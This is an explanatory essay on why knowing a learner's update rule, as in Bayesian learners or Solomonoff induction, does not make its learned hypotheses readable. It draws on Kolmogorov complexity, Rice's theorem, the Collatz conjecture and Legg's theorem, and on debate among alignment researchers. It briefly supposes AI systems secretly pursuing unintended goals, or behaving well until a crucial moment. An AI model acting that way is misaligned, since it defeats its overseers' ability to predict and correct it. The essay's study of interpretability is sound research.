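# Transparent learning algorithms that produce opaque hypotheses

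## The objection to trusting a learner because its rule is known

A learning algorithm uses data to produce something that makes predictions or choices. People write the algorithm but not its product, which depends on the data and can be far larger than the algorithm. Deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, is the extreme case. Its training code adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, to improve a neural network's predictions. The code is fairly short and engineers know what each line does, but no one can explain most of what the resulting numbers do.

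Some researchers hope that an AI built from an algorithm people understand, usually one based on probability theory, would be safer than one produced by deep learning. They work mostly in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety that looks for a mathematical account of what it is to hold beliefs and pursue goals. The objection is that a person can know exactly how a learner arrives at its beliefs and still be unable to read those beliefs. How serious this objection is depends on what people mean by "understand", which is easiest to see with a learner small enough to work through by hand.

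### A learner small enough to read

A learner has to predict several flips of a coin. It has three *hypotheses*, which are candidate accounts of how the data arise, and each assigns probabilities to what comes next. The first is that the coin is fair, the second that it lands heads 80% of the time, and the third that it lands heads 20% of the time. Together they make up the *hypothesis class*, the set of all hypotheses the learner can use. Before the first flip, each hypothesis has a weight called its *prior* probability, say 1/2 for the fair coin and 1/4 for each of the others.

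The flips come out heads, heads, tails, heads. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gave to the data that in fact turned up, so for the heads-heavy coin it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.1024. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$P(h\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(D\mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here *h* is a hypothesis and *D* the data. The new weights are the *posterior*.

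| Hypothesis | Chance of heads | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 0.03125 | 0.535 |
| Heads-heavy | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.1024 | 0.02560 | 0.438 |
| Tails-heavy | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.0064 | 0.00160 | 0.027 |

The heads-heavy coin fits these flips better, but the fair coin still leads because it started with twice the weight. To predict the next flip, the learner averages the three forecasts by posterior weight, which gives about a 62% chance of heads. Over many flips, the weight concentrates on whichever hypothesis fits best. If the coin lands heads 65% of the time, none of the three hypotheses is true, and the learner will settle on whichever is closest. Many theorems about learners therefore assume *realizability*, meaning that the hypothesis class contains the true process.

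The algebra of Bayes' rule stays the same if each hypothesis is instead a computer program that reads the data so far and outputs probabilities for what comes next. Because there are infinitely many programs, their prior weights have to come from a formula, and the usual one favours short programs.

The measure behind that recipe is *Kolmogorov complexity*. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer, meaning a computer that can run any program. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has a tiny K, because the short program "print 01 half a million times" outputs it. A record of a million fair coin flips almost certainly has a K close to a million, because no program that outputs it is much shorter than one that lists every flip. Changing the universal computer changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x. No program can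 compute K for every x. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with K above a million. That string would then be the output of a program far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts its K being above a million.

K measures length, not ease of understanding. For example, a program of a few lines can take a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat. Mathematicians still have not proved that every starting number eventually reaches 1 (the Collatz conjecture). So even a short hypothesis can be *opaque*, meaning that people have its full text but cannot work out in practice what it means or what it will do. Larger hypotheses are opaque because there is too much to read.

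### Rule, content and limits

A person might know three separate things about a learner. The first is its rule, which consists of the hypothesis class, the prior and how the weights change. A learner whose rule is fully known is a *transparent learning algorithm*. The second is its content, meaning what the world is like according to the hypotheses with most of the weight. The third is a limit on how wrong or how harmful the learner can be.

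We have all three for the coin learner. The table shows the content, and we also know a limit before any flips. Because the heads-heavy hypothesis holds a quarter of the starting weight, the learner always gives a sequence of flips at least a quarter of the probability that the hypothesis gives it.

When the hypotheses are programs, we still know the rule completely, and for any data it determines which programs gain weight. But we can no longer readily tell what the learner has learned. People could interpret "0.8" because the designer decided before the first flip that it would stand for the chance of heads, whereas nobody decided what the four-thousandth line of a learned program stands for, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify it. The limit still holds, because the argument about a quarter of the weight works with any program in place of the heads-heavy coin, whatever fraction of the prior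 that program holds, and doesn't require anyone to read the program.

### Where the objection comes from

The dispute developed around a phrase used by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for many years the main center for agent foundations research. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, first published in June 2022, is his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In one item, he complains that nobody has any idea what goes on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices and tensors of floating-point numbers" that make up a neural network. He adds that graphs of where a network directs its attention don't help us tell whether it was planning to kill us. He used similar words on Twitter the same year, and many readers took him to mean that people should build AI out of something else.

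The list includes another complaint, which discussions tend to omit. Yudkowsky also thinks the material inside the matrices is very likely alien and would translate badly into human thinking, even for someone who could see past the numbers. Changing the format might resolve the complaint about the numbers, but it would not by itself make the concepts less alien.

In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Cole Wyeth (2025) challenges the alternative, which he pictures as a beautiful, carefully commented program for intelligence. Wyeth works on agent foundations and thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible. But he argues that such an algorithm would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise, so starting from something short may not make the result any safer. One of his reasons is that deep learning already behaves this way, since simple training algorithms produce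 very complicated transformers (the networks behind language models). His other reasons are Shane Legg's (2006) proof, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, that a predictor able to learn complex sequences must itself be complex, and the fact that a fully compressed program has no visible pattern.

Wyeth also appeals to Blum's speedup theorem, according to which some problems have no fastest algorithm, because for every algorithm that solves them there is a much faster one. A commenter who went through the proof pointed out that the faster algorithm gains its speed from a stored table of answers that the slower one has to compute at length. This fits Wyeth's picture fairly well, since improvement in that picture means accumulating particular facts. But Wyeth calls the whole essay "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification", which is accurate, because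 the theorems are about extreme cases and applying them to a future AI is a guess.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion in a comment under Wyeth's essay, but he argued from the complexity of the world rather than the theory of algorithms. He asked whether "tires are usually black" is in the AI's source code. If it is, then so is everything else of that sort, and the code is enormous and unreadable, because there are many kinds of tire, some are not black, and the black ones stop looking black when they get muddy. If it isn't, then the source code defines a learning algorithm that has to learn about tires from data. That algorithm may well be simple and legible, but so was the learning algorithm for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which Yudkowsky has always counted as inscrutable.

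In August 2025, Byrnes put the question to a wider group and asked whether anyone would be better off if the 175 billion numbers in GPT-3 were instead 175 billion unlabelled arrows in a causal diagram. He also did not see how to shrink such a diagram to a readable size, because an ordinary adult knows about 20,000 words, and each has exceptions like the ones about mud.

In *Modeling versus Implementation* (2025), Wyeth wrote that MIRI, as he understood it, had intended to build glass-box agents on Bayesian decision theory. A commenter who had helped write a paper on how MIRI's research might pay off said this was wrong. According to the commenter, the researchers were trying to find out what they were confused about, a safe design was at most a distant outcome, and only two of the routes the paper described involved building agents. The commenter was closer to the work, so MIRI's plan was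 probably looser than its critics suppose. But others do hope that knowing a learner's rule will let them trust it. Wyeth names two theorists, Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, who he believes want to turn their theories into running code, and a group of cognitive scientists who already write learners that search for programs.

### The objection, step by step

Put together, the argument runs like this:

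1. A highly capable AI has to use a vast number of particular facts about the world.
2. People cannot write those facts in by hand, so a learning algorithm has to find them.
3. Knowing a learner's prior and update rule does not tell anyone what its heavily weighted hypotheses mean or how they will behave in new situations.
4. Hypotheses that hold so many facts will be too large or tangled for people to read, whatever format they come in.
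5. Whether the AI is safe depends on what it does with those hypotheses.
6. So knowledge of the rule, taken alone, gives little assurance that the AI is safe.

Few people in this debate dispute that AI systems need vast numbers of facts and have to learn them. The standard warning against writing them by hand is Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to record common sense as logical statements. It took decades of work and fell far behind systems that learn from data.

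The move from coins to programs already showed, as a point of logic, that a learner's rule does not supply the content of its hypotheses. GPT-3 is the usual example, but it proves a little less than people think. Researchers know the training procedure of a neural network, but, as someone replying to Byrnes's comment under Wyeth's essay pointed out, it is not clear why the trained network generalizes successfully. A Bayesian learner has an explicit prior, whereas the nearest equivalent in a neural network is a set of tendencies, implicit in the architecture and training method, that researchers are still trying to characterize. GPT-3 therefore shows that a *short* rule can produce an unreadable result. It leaves open whether an *understood* rule has an advantage that a short one lacks.

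Knowing a learner's rule probably helps somewhat. Another commenter under Wyeth's essay observed that a well-understood design can rule out particular failures. For example, an AI whose probabilities have tight bounds cannot fall for Pascal's mugging, in which someone promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs every other consideration. The same commenter added that safety requires blocking all the failures, and that understanding an AI well often just means knowing how it will kill you. Wyeth would accept most of this. He expects a deeper theory of intelligence to lead to safer algorithms, mainly because designers could choose more wisely what the algorithm optimizes. He doubts that a short algorithm helps even with that choice. A transformer is trained on a very simple target, predicting the next word accurately, yet people still cannot be sure that the finished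 network is not pursuing a different one.

The argument then depends mostly on two steps. The first is the claim that no format will keep a large hypothesis readable. The second is the inference from "safety depends on what the AI does with its hypotheses" to "people must read the hypotheses". The argument needs this inference for unreadable content to count against safety, but the bound on the coin learner already gives some reason to doubt it.

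### Whether logic and probability read any better

John Wentworth, an agent-foundations researcher, made the best case for the claim about formats in 2022. He started from a textbook diagram in the style of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation. In it, the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, rain or the sprinkler makes the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks clear because of its labels, which the mathematics doesn't use. If they were replaced with random strings, every calculation would come out the same, but a reader couldn't tell what the model is about. With other labels, the same diagram could describe how someone's sleep depends on exercise and room temperature.

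Wentworth saw the whole problem of interpretability as working out what a model's internal parts correspond to in the world, and he thought it was equally unsolved for a node in a causal diagram and for a neuron. He thought deep learning might even be the luckier outcome, since with unlabelled numbers people can at least see how little they know. Lipton (2016) had already raised similar doubts in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, questioning the common assertion that simple linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not, and complaining that many papers claimed interpretability without saying what they meant by it.

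Unlike Wentworth, who focused on labels, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) argues in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* that the difficulty comes from the subject matter and has little to do with matrices. People can talk about anything, real or not, so a model that predicts all human text has to encode something like an understanding of the entire world. Any model that did this as well as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would be very hard to interpret at first. Matrices might even be the easiest to interpret of the systems known to be capable of general intelligence. A brain's neurons fire asynchronously, and even measuring the strength of one connection in something brain-like could be a large undertaking. In artificial networks, researchers have already found individual neurons that respond to one concept, and have edited a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

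Nobody can check the central prediction, because no one has built a model of another kind that predicts text as well as GPT-4. 1a3orn offers it as a confident guess, and it seems right for models that learn from all of human writing.

Wentworth's equivalence is easier to dispute. One reason is size, as Byrnes noted. A probabilistic model that does with five unlabelled parts what takes a network five thousand is plainly more readable, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is readable and the comparison stops mattering. Another reason is structure. Finding that a neural network runs a known method of probabilistic inference over a large web of variables would be a major discovery even if every variable were unlabelled, and anyone who builds a system out of such a web knows this about it from the start. People also understand some large models, at least collectively, such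 as the physics inside a commercial game engine. But people wrote those part by part, knowing what each part was for, and understanding becomes harder when a learner supplies the parts.

### What a "scrutable" AI might be

When Byrnes asked what the alternative to inscrutable matrices was supposed to be, the answers he got described quite different things.

The objection applies directly to the most demanding kind of transparency, an AI whose facts people can read, for example by looking up its entry on tires. If there are as many facts as Byrnes says, no person can survey them, and nothing requires a learner to organize them under headings that people would recognize.

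Others had hoped only that people would know the *format* of what the learner produced. Its concepts would be data structures of a known type, each doing a known job, even if there were a billion of them. The objection is weaker against this hope, because a person who knew which part of the system held predictions and which part held plans would know where to look, even though the entries would still lack labels. People generally don't know where to look in a neural network.

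A third group was content to leave the *world model* unreadable. A world model is a hypothesis that represents the state of the environment and how it changes, and an AI much more capable than people would have to know things about the world that they don't. On this view, people need to read only the goals, which could be short. The objection doesn't apply directly to this version, but it still applies indirectly, because a goal can refer only to what the world model represents, in the world model's own *ontology*, the set of concepts it uses to describe the world. If no one can tell which of those concepts corresponds to a human being, a readable instruction to protect human beings is not much use. A strange world model can also lead an AI with a sound goal to act in unexpected ways. For example, an AI with the goal of making paperclips might calculate that it is inside a simulation whose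 operators will make paperclips in the real world if it does something unrelated.

The last answer goes back to MIRI's early years, when the plan, according to one respondent, was to write down a goal and prove that the AI would keep it through every round of self-improvement. The finished system could then be completely inscrutable. The objection does not apply to such a proof, which would limit the system's behaviour without requiring anyone to read the content of its hypotheses. But nobody has such a proof for any capable learner, or an agreed statement of what it should prove. One respondent drew a lesson from computer security, where engineers make complex software secure by restricting how they build it, and struggle to prove even modest things about a program that somebody else built without proof in mind. Similarly, a designer who wants to prove theorems about a learner's behaviour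 should keep problems like the Collatz conjecture out of its hypotheses from the start.

Someone who still hopes to trust a learner because its rule is known can reply in three ways. First, the designer can restrict the hypothesis class to hypotheses that people can read, or whose parts have meanings fixed in advance, and accept any loss of predictive power. Second, the designer can leave the hypotheses unread and prove a *content-independent guarantee*, which is a limit on error, harm or regret (how far the learner falls short of the best available alternative) that holds whatever the hypotheses contain. Third, there may be reason to expect that any learner that predicts the world well will arrive at many of the concepts people already use, so that even a very large hypothesis would be readable where it matters.

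## Solomonoff induction, a short rule that ranges over every program

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is the coin learner with every possible computer program in place of the three coins. Nobody can run it, but it matters to the dispute because its rule is about as short and well understood as a learner's rule could be. If knowing the rule were ever enough to understand a learner, it should be enough for this one. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, combined it with a rule for choosing actions and described the result as a universal theory "without adjustable parameters".

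### The prior in one line

Fix a universal computer U. It reads a program as a string of bits and prints more bits, possibly forever. The data so far are also a string of bits, x, since people can encode any kind of record that way. The *universal prior* gives x the probability

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\mathrm{length}(p)}$$

The sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and the star stands for whatever the program prints afterwards. A ten-bit program contributes 1/1024, and an eleven-bit program contributes half as much. The sum leaves out any program that would still print x without its last bits, because otherwise the same program would count many times with different padding at the end.

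*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains this with coin flips. If a fair coin decides each bit of a program fed to U, the chance of producing a particular ten-bit program is 1/1024, and M(x) is the chance that the output begins with x. Short programs get more weight because there are more ways to pad them to a given length. If all 100-bit programs start with equal weight, a ten-bit program appears among them in 2⁹⁰ padded versions, which together hold 1/1024 of the total, whereas a program that needs all 100 bits appears once.

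Each program in the sum prints one fixed sequence, so it is a hypothesis that gives every bit a probability of 0 or 1. The learner's uncertainty comes from mixing these hypotheses. In another version, the hypotheses are themselves probabilistic, and each has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its Kolmogorov complexity. Rathmanner and Hutter report that the two versions agree up to a constant factor.

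The formula and a description of U completely specify Solomonoff induction. U could be an interpreter for a small programming language, which takes perhaps a page to describe. The method needs no separate update rule, because the predictions follow from M by ordinary conditional probability.

### One update by hand

Imagine a toy machine on which only four programs print anything.

| Program | Length in bits | Starting weight | Output | Share after 0101 | Share after 01010 |
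|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 3 | 8/64 | 000000… | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat the pair 01 | 4 | 4/64 | 010101… | 4/6 | 4/5 |
| Print 0, then always the opposite of the last bit | 6 | 1/64 | 010101… | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| Print 0101, then only 1s | 6 | 1/64 | 010111… | 1/6 | 0 |

The data so far are 0101. The program that prints only 0s started with the most weight, but the second bit ruled it out. The other three programs have a total weight of 6/64, so M(0101) = 6/64. Those that print a 0 next have a total weight of 5/64, so M(01010) = 5/64. The learner divides 5/64 by 6/64 and predicts a 0 with probability 5/6.

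If the next bit is 0, the learner discards the program that switches to 1s and rescales the remaining weights, 4/64 and 1/64, to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule with likelihoods that are always 0 or 1.

On a real universal machine, infinitely many programs produce output that begins with x, so no one can carry out this step exactly. A person could run more and more programs side by side and add a program's weight to a running total whenever its output reaches x. The total climbs towards M(x), but nobody can tell how close it is, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print x on the next one. The predictions are harder still to compute, because each is a ratio of two such totals. The philosopher Sterkenburg explains in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that an approximation to the ratio need not improve steadily, so more computing can make the estimate worse. A person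 can therefore know the whole rule and still be unable to work out the posterior.

### What the posterior contains

If someone had the posterior anyway, as an endless list of programs in order of weight, the top of the list might be a sensible place to start reading. A program *n* bits longer than the shortest one has only 2⁻ⁿ times its weight. The shortest program roughly dominates the sum, as Rathmanner and Hutter say, but Sterkenburg notes that M(x) and the length of the shortest description don't match exactly, even up to a constant factor.

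The programs with the most weight all reproduce the data but can differ in every other way. In the toy example, one program repeats a pair and another flips the last bit. They print the same sequence forever, so no observation will change the 4-to-1 ratio between their weights, which depends only on their lengths. Scientific theories can also match in this way. In Tycho Brahe's system the planets go round the Sun while the Sun goes round the Earth, and it can give the same positions in the sky as a system in which the Earth moves. A learner given only those positions would keep programs of both kinds. Its belief about whether the Earth moves would consist only of a weight for each system, reflecting how many bits that system takes to write down.

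Rathmanner and Hutter write that, from a purely utilitarian point of view, only the predictions matter and not the models. That is reasonable for forecasting, where a proved limit on the learner's total error holds whatever the programs contain. But it means giving up on reading the learner's hypotheses about the world.

Programs also have no labels. Wentworth made this complaint about causal diagrams, but the problem is worse under the universal prior, which penalizes labels. A twenty-character label takes 160 bits in a common encoding, so adding one that has no other function multiplies a program's weight by 2⁻¹⁶⁰ without changing its predictions.

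Under the known rule, a person can count the bits of any two programs that fit the data and calculate exactly how much more weight one has than the other. They can do this without understanding either program. The training code of a neural network does not provide such a comparison.

### Why no checker works on every program

People might not need to understand a hypothesis if they had a tool that could check whether it would ever do some particular thing. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s, rules out a tool that can do this for every program. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how they are written, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

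The proof starts from a simpler question, which is whether a program ever finishes. Suppose that a checker could always answer it. Number all the programs, and write a new one that does the following with an input *n*:

1. Use the checker to find out whether program number *n* finishes when given *n* as its input.
2. If it does, run it and return its answer plus one.
3. If it doesn't, return 0.

The new program always finishes, and it must be on the numbered list, say at number *k*. Given the input *k*, it would have to return its own answer plus one, which is impossible. So the checker can't exist. Alan Turing proved this in 1936, and Sterkenburg uses the same add-one trick to show that no program can list all the programs that always finish.

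Answering other questions about a program's behaviour can be at least as hard as determining whether a program finishes. One example is whether a hypothesis will ever predict a 1. For any program A, we can build a hypothesis that runs A one step at a time, prints a 0 after each step, and prints a 1 if A finishes. A tool that could determine whether this hypothesis ever predicts a 1 could also determine whether A finishes, which no tool can do for every A. Rice showed that a similar construction works for every property his theorem covers.

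The constructed hypothesis is a fair example of what worries people about unread programs. It produces each prediction promptly and agrees with "print 0 forever" for as long as A keeps running, but no one can tell from its past predictions whether it will ever do something else.

But Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, and people can understand many particular ones. Rathmanner and Hutter give a one-line loop that prints a thousand 9s, and anyone who knows the programming language can see what it does. The theorem also assumes that programs can run without limit. A tool can find out what a hypothesis will do in its next million steps by running it for that long. If the hypothesis responds to incoming data, the tool would have to try every possible stream of data, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ streams of just 100 bits. Every AI that people build will run for a limited time on a limited machine,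 so the obstacle to checking it is the amount of computation required, which may be enormous, and not Rice's theorem.

### A few lines that resist analysis

The Collatz problem suggests that trouble isn't limited to contrived programs, such as one with an arbitrary program A hidden inside it. The Collatz rule is to halve even numbers, and to triple odd ones and add one. Starting from 5, it gives 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1 and climbs as high as 9,232 on the way.

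The conjecture is easy to turn into a hypothesis. A program goes through the starting numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, applies the rule to each until it reaches 1, prints a 0, and moves on to the next. The program prints 0s forever if the conjecture is true, but if any starting number never reaches 1, it gets stuck on that number and prints nothing more. A beginner could explain each of the program's ten or so lines, but nobody knows whether it will print 0s forever or get stuck.

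Mathematicians have worked on the problem for decades. *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* (Evans, 2026) quotes Paul Erdős as saying, "Mathematics may not be ready for such problems." Computers have checked every starting number up to more than 10²⁰, and all of them reach 1. In autumn 2026 ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work together on proofs, listed a manuscript in which Lech Mazur claims that at least some fixed fraction of starting numbers *n* reach 1 within 10.46 ln(*n*) steps. A computer had checked the formal proof, but the site still described the review as open. Even if the result stands, it doesn't settle whether the ten-line program will ever stop, because a single exception among the remaining numbers would stop it.

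The Collatz conjecture may be just a hard problem that someone will solve, and no one has shown that it is beyond proof. But John Conway proved in 1972 that no procedure can answer the same kind of question for all rules of this type, so the difficulty extends beyond the contrived programs in Rice's theorem to fairly natural ones. No one knows how many of the programs that gain weight from real data would be like this.

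A commenter on *Glass box learners want to be black box* thought that people could probably build capable systems with a transparent structure, but that the systems' behaviour might still not be transparent, since even very simple dynamic systems can behave unpredictably. The Collatz program illustrates this distinction between structure and behaviour.

### Whether compressed knowledge looks like noise

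In the essay itself, Wyeth makes a stronger claim, about the text of the program. He argues that a maximally compressed object looks like noise because, by definition, it can't be compressed further. To the extent that understanding is compression, he pictures acquiring deep knowledge as filling a brain with what looks like white noise from the outside, though the right machine could execute it.

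The shortest program p that prints a string x cannot itself be compressed by much. Suppose a much shorter program q printed p. Then the instruction "run q, then run whatever it prints", followed by q itself, would print x. The instruction has a fixed length, so if q were short enough, the whole thing would be shorter than p, and p would not be the shortest program. A string that cannot be compressed also passes the usual statistical tests of randomness, because a shorter program could exploit any pattern that a test could detect.

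Even a program that no one can shorten may have structure that people could understand. No part of it is redundant, but each part may have a purpose that someone who knows the machine could work out. The shortest program for a very long run of 9s presumably contains a digit and some way of counting, even if its bits look arbitrary to someone who doesn't know how U reads them. Newton's law of gravitation is only a few symbols long and would be hard to shorten, and its brevity helps make it easy to understand.

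Output that looks like noise can also come from a short rule. *Rule 30*, a page on the hobby website Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, describes a rule that fills in rows of black and white squares. Each new square is black when exactly one of two conditions holds: the square above and to its left is black, or at least one of the other two squares above it (directly above, or above and to the right) is black. The column down the middle of the pattern passes standard tests of randomness, and for many years it supplied random whole numbers to the software package Mathematica. Nobody has proved whether the column ever starts to repeat, so this is another case where people understand the rule but not its long-run behaviour.

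Wyeth's picture is more convincing for facts that don't follow from anything shorter, such as a record of fair coin flips. Much of what an AI would need to know is like this, including street plans, people's names and the exceptions to the rule about black tires. The shortest program for a rich record of the world would probably contain some general laws and a huge list of particular facts, packed together without the repetition and headings that help a reader find things.

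Decompressing a novel gives back readable text, but running a hypothesis gives back the data and predictions. Any explanation it contains appears only in the intermediate steps of the computation, and people would have to work out what those steps represent, as they now do with neural networks. The noise argument leaves open whether compression at least tends to divide a program into parts with separate jobs.

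### Which universal machine

Hutter's phrase "without adjustable parameters" leaves out the choice of universal machine, U. Changing the machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any string, however complex, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1. They call this "more of a philosophical nuisance", because such a machine would need the string built into it. They therefore insist on a natural machine, meaning one with a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. But they also say that there is no agreed reference machine, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular.

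The choice of machine may not matter much for ordinary forecasting. If two machines can simulate each other with 100-bit interpreters, the weights they give a program can differ by a factor of up to about 10³⁰, which a moderate amount of data will often overcome. The choice matters more when programs agree on all the data so far. Suppose one program repeats 01 forever, and another repeats 01 for the first million bits and then prints only 1s. The first million bits fit both equally well, so the prediction for what comes next depends on which program is shorter. On most machines the second is longer, because it has to specify when to switch. On a machine with a built-in instruction for that switch, the second could be shorter, and the learner would then confidently predict the change.

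Safety questions are often of this kind, since people want to know what an AI will predict in situations unlike any it has encountered. Some theorists worry that programs that predict well until some crucial moment could hold much of the weight.

Sterkenburg thinks the usual argument about constants is less reassuring than it seems. For any given sequence, two universal priors can assign probabilities in any ratio, depending on the machines. As data accumulates with two fixed machines, a certain average of the probabilities converges, but this doesn't guarantee that the predictions converge on every sequence. He also points out that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing the weights in the mixture, which a universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

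The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a broader objection to calling the method universal. He argued in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any such predictor, a short procedure can generate a computable sequence that the predictor never learns, by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most 50%. Solomonoff induction escapes this argument only because nobody can compute its predictions. Any version that people can run has to limit the programs or their running time, so Putnam's argument applies to it.

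Calling a working system an approximation to Solomonoff induction therefore gives very little information about it. Sterkenburg observes that any computable predictor counts as an approximation for a suitable choice of universal machine and limits. He applies this point to an experiment by Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025), who randomly set the numbers in small neural networks and recorded which functions the networks computed. Simple functions, as measured by a standard compression method, came up far more often than complex ones, and the researchers noted a resemblance to Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but doubts that the resemblance explains anything. He thinks it is more useful to ask which kinds of data suit that particular preference for simplicity and which don't.

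He seems right about this, and the point applies equally to a learner with an explicit prior. The formula for M gives every computable sequence some weight and, on the chosen machine, gives longer programs less. To know what a working version will predict in an unfamiliar situation, people would also need to know which machine its designers chose and which programs they left out.

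## Legg's theorem on why general predictors must be complex

Solomonoff induction has a short rule and can learn any sequence that a program can print, but nobody can run it. In 2006, Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that a program people can run cannot be both short and nearly as general. His proof does not show that every capable learner must become unreadable, though some people now cite it as a reason to expect this.

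### What it takes to learn a sequence

Legg's setting is generous to the learner. A *predictor* is a program that takes any finite string of bits and always halts with one bit, its guess at what comes next. It can use unlimited time, memory and data. It *learns to predict* an infinite sequence if it makes only finitely many errors, so that from some point *m* onwards every guess is right:

$$p(x_1x_2\ldots x_n)=x_{n+1}\quad\text{for all } n\ge m$$

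A predictor has learned a sequence once it stops making errors for good, even if nobody can tell that it has. The number of errors it makes before then doesn't matter, whether it is two or a billion.

The complexity of an infinite sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and the complexity of a predictor, K(p), is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. For any single sequence that a program can print, it is easy to construct a predictor that ignores the data and outputs the sequence. This predictor is hardly longer than the program that prints the sequence. Prediction becomes difficult when one predictor has to work for many sequences.

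### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

One predictor guesses whichever bit has appeared more often so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. It gets every bit wrong on the sequence made up of the opposite of each guess.

| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |

The result is the simple alternating sequence 10101…, and the predictor gets every bit wrong. An obvious fix is to predict 0 for the first two bits and then repeat the bit from two places back. The new predictor learns 10101…, but the same construction now produces 11001100…, and it gets every bit of that sequence wrong.

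The trick works on any predictor, and it is essentially the one behind Putnam's objection to universal learning. Legg also keeps count of the bits. A program that prints the defeating sequence needs a copy of the predictor, plus fixed instructions for running it, flipping its guess and feeding the result back in. So the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor it defeats:

$$K(\omega)\le K(p)+c$$

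Here ω is the defeating sequence, and *c* is the same for all predictors. A predictor can't avoid defeat by guessing at random, because the program can print whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess.

### The theorem and its matching upper limit

Suppose that a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. It fails on its own defeating sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above *n*. But the complexity of that sequence is at most K(p) + *c*. Therefore

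$$K(p)>n-c$$

If *c* were 200 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits would have to be more than 9,800 bits long, however it was written.

Legg also shows that it need not be much longer. The natural approach is to run every program of up to *n* bits and copy one that agrees with the data, but some of those programs get stuck, and no general method can identify them. Legg's predictor gets around this by storing one number, *h*, which is how many of the programs print forever. To guess bit *k* + 1, it does the following:

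1. Run all the programs side by side until *h* of them have printed *k* + 1 bits.
2. Keep those whose first *k* bits match the data.
3. Take the earliest of these in a fixed order, and guess the bit it printed next.

A program that will later get stuck may take one of the *h* places at first, but it prints only finitely many bits. Eventually every place goes to a program that prints forever, and the data rule out those whose output doesn't match. Since *h* is less than 2ⁿ⁺¹, writing it down takes *n* + 1 bits, plus about 2 log₂(*n* + 1) more to mark where it ends. For *n* = 10,000, the total is about 10,028 bits, plus a fixed number for the instructions.

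### Predictors whose power nobody can prove

Legg also shows that, for large *n*, a consistent system of axioms rich enough to express the claim that a given program learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* cannot prove it for any predictor, even though it is true of infinitely many. A program could go through all possible proofs in the system until it found one that established the claim for some predictor, then print that predictor and stop. This program would contain the axioms, instructions for listing proofs, and the number *n*, which takes only about log₂(*n*) bits, so for large *n* it would be much shorter than *n* bits. But any predictor it found would have a complexity of about *n* or more, so a program that short could not print it. The search must therefore fail, which means that no such proof exists.

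*On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) repeats the argument and corrects an inequality that was reversed in the 2006 version. Both versions estimate that, for reasonable choices of axioms and universal machine, proofs become impossible when *n* is around 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text.

Legg concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. His theorem limits what can be proved about an AI before running it, but only for one ambitious claim, that a program learns *every* sequence up to *n*. Legg proves that his own predictor works if *h* is correct, so the part that cannot be proved from the axioms is the value of *h*. The theorem doesn't rule out a proof that a learner's errors or harm will stay below some limit, which is a different kind of claim.

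### From complex to inscrutable

In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth applies the theorem to language models. He points out that people care little about how well a transformer predicts during training. They use the finished model, which can learn new patterns from the text in its prompt (researchers call this *in-context learning* and often compare it to Solomonoff induction). Wyeth therefore treats the finished model, rather than the short algorithm that trained it, as the predictor in Legg's theorem.

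Someone replying to Byrnes's question about inscrutable matrices took Legg to have shown that a computable learner can predict complex sequences only by being equally complex. The respondent concluded that AIs would become more complicated as they improve, and that their learned parts would become harder to interpret. The respondent also thought that much of the reason for MIRI's failure could have been predicted from the theorem, and that trying to fully understand a learned system had been futile.

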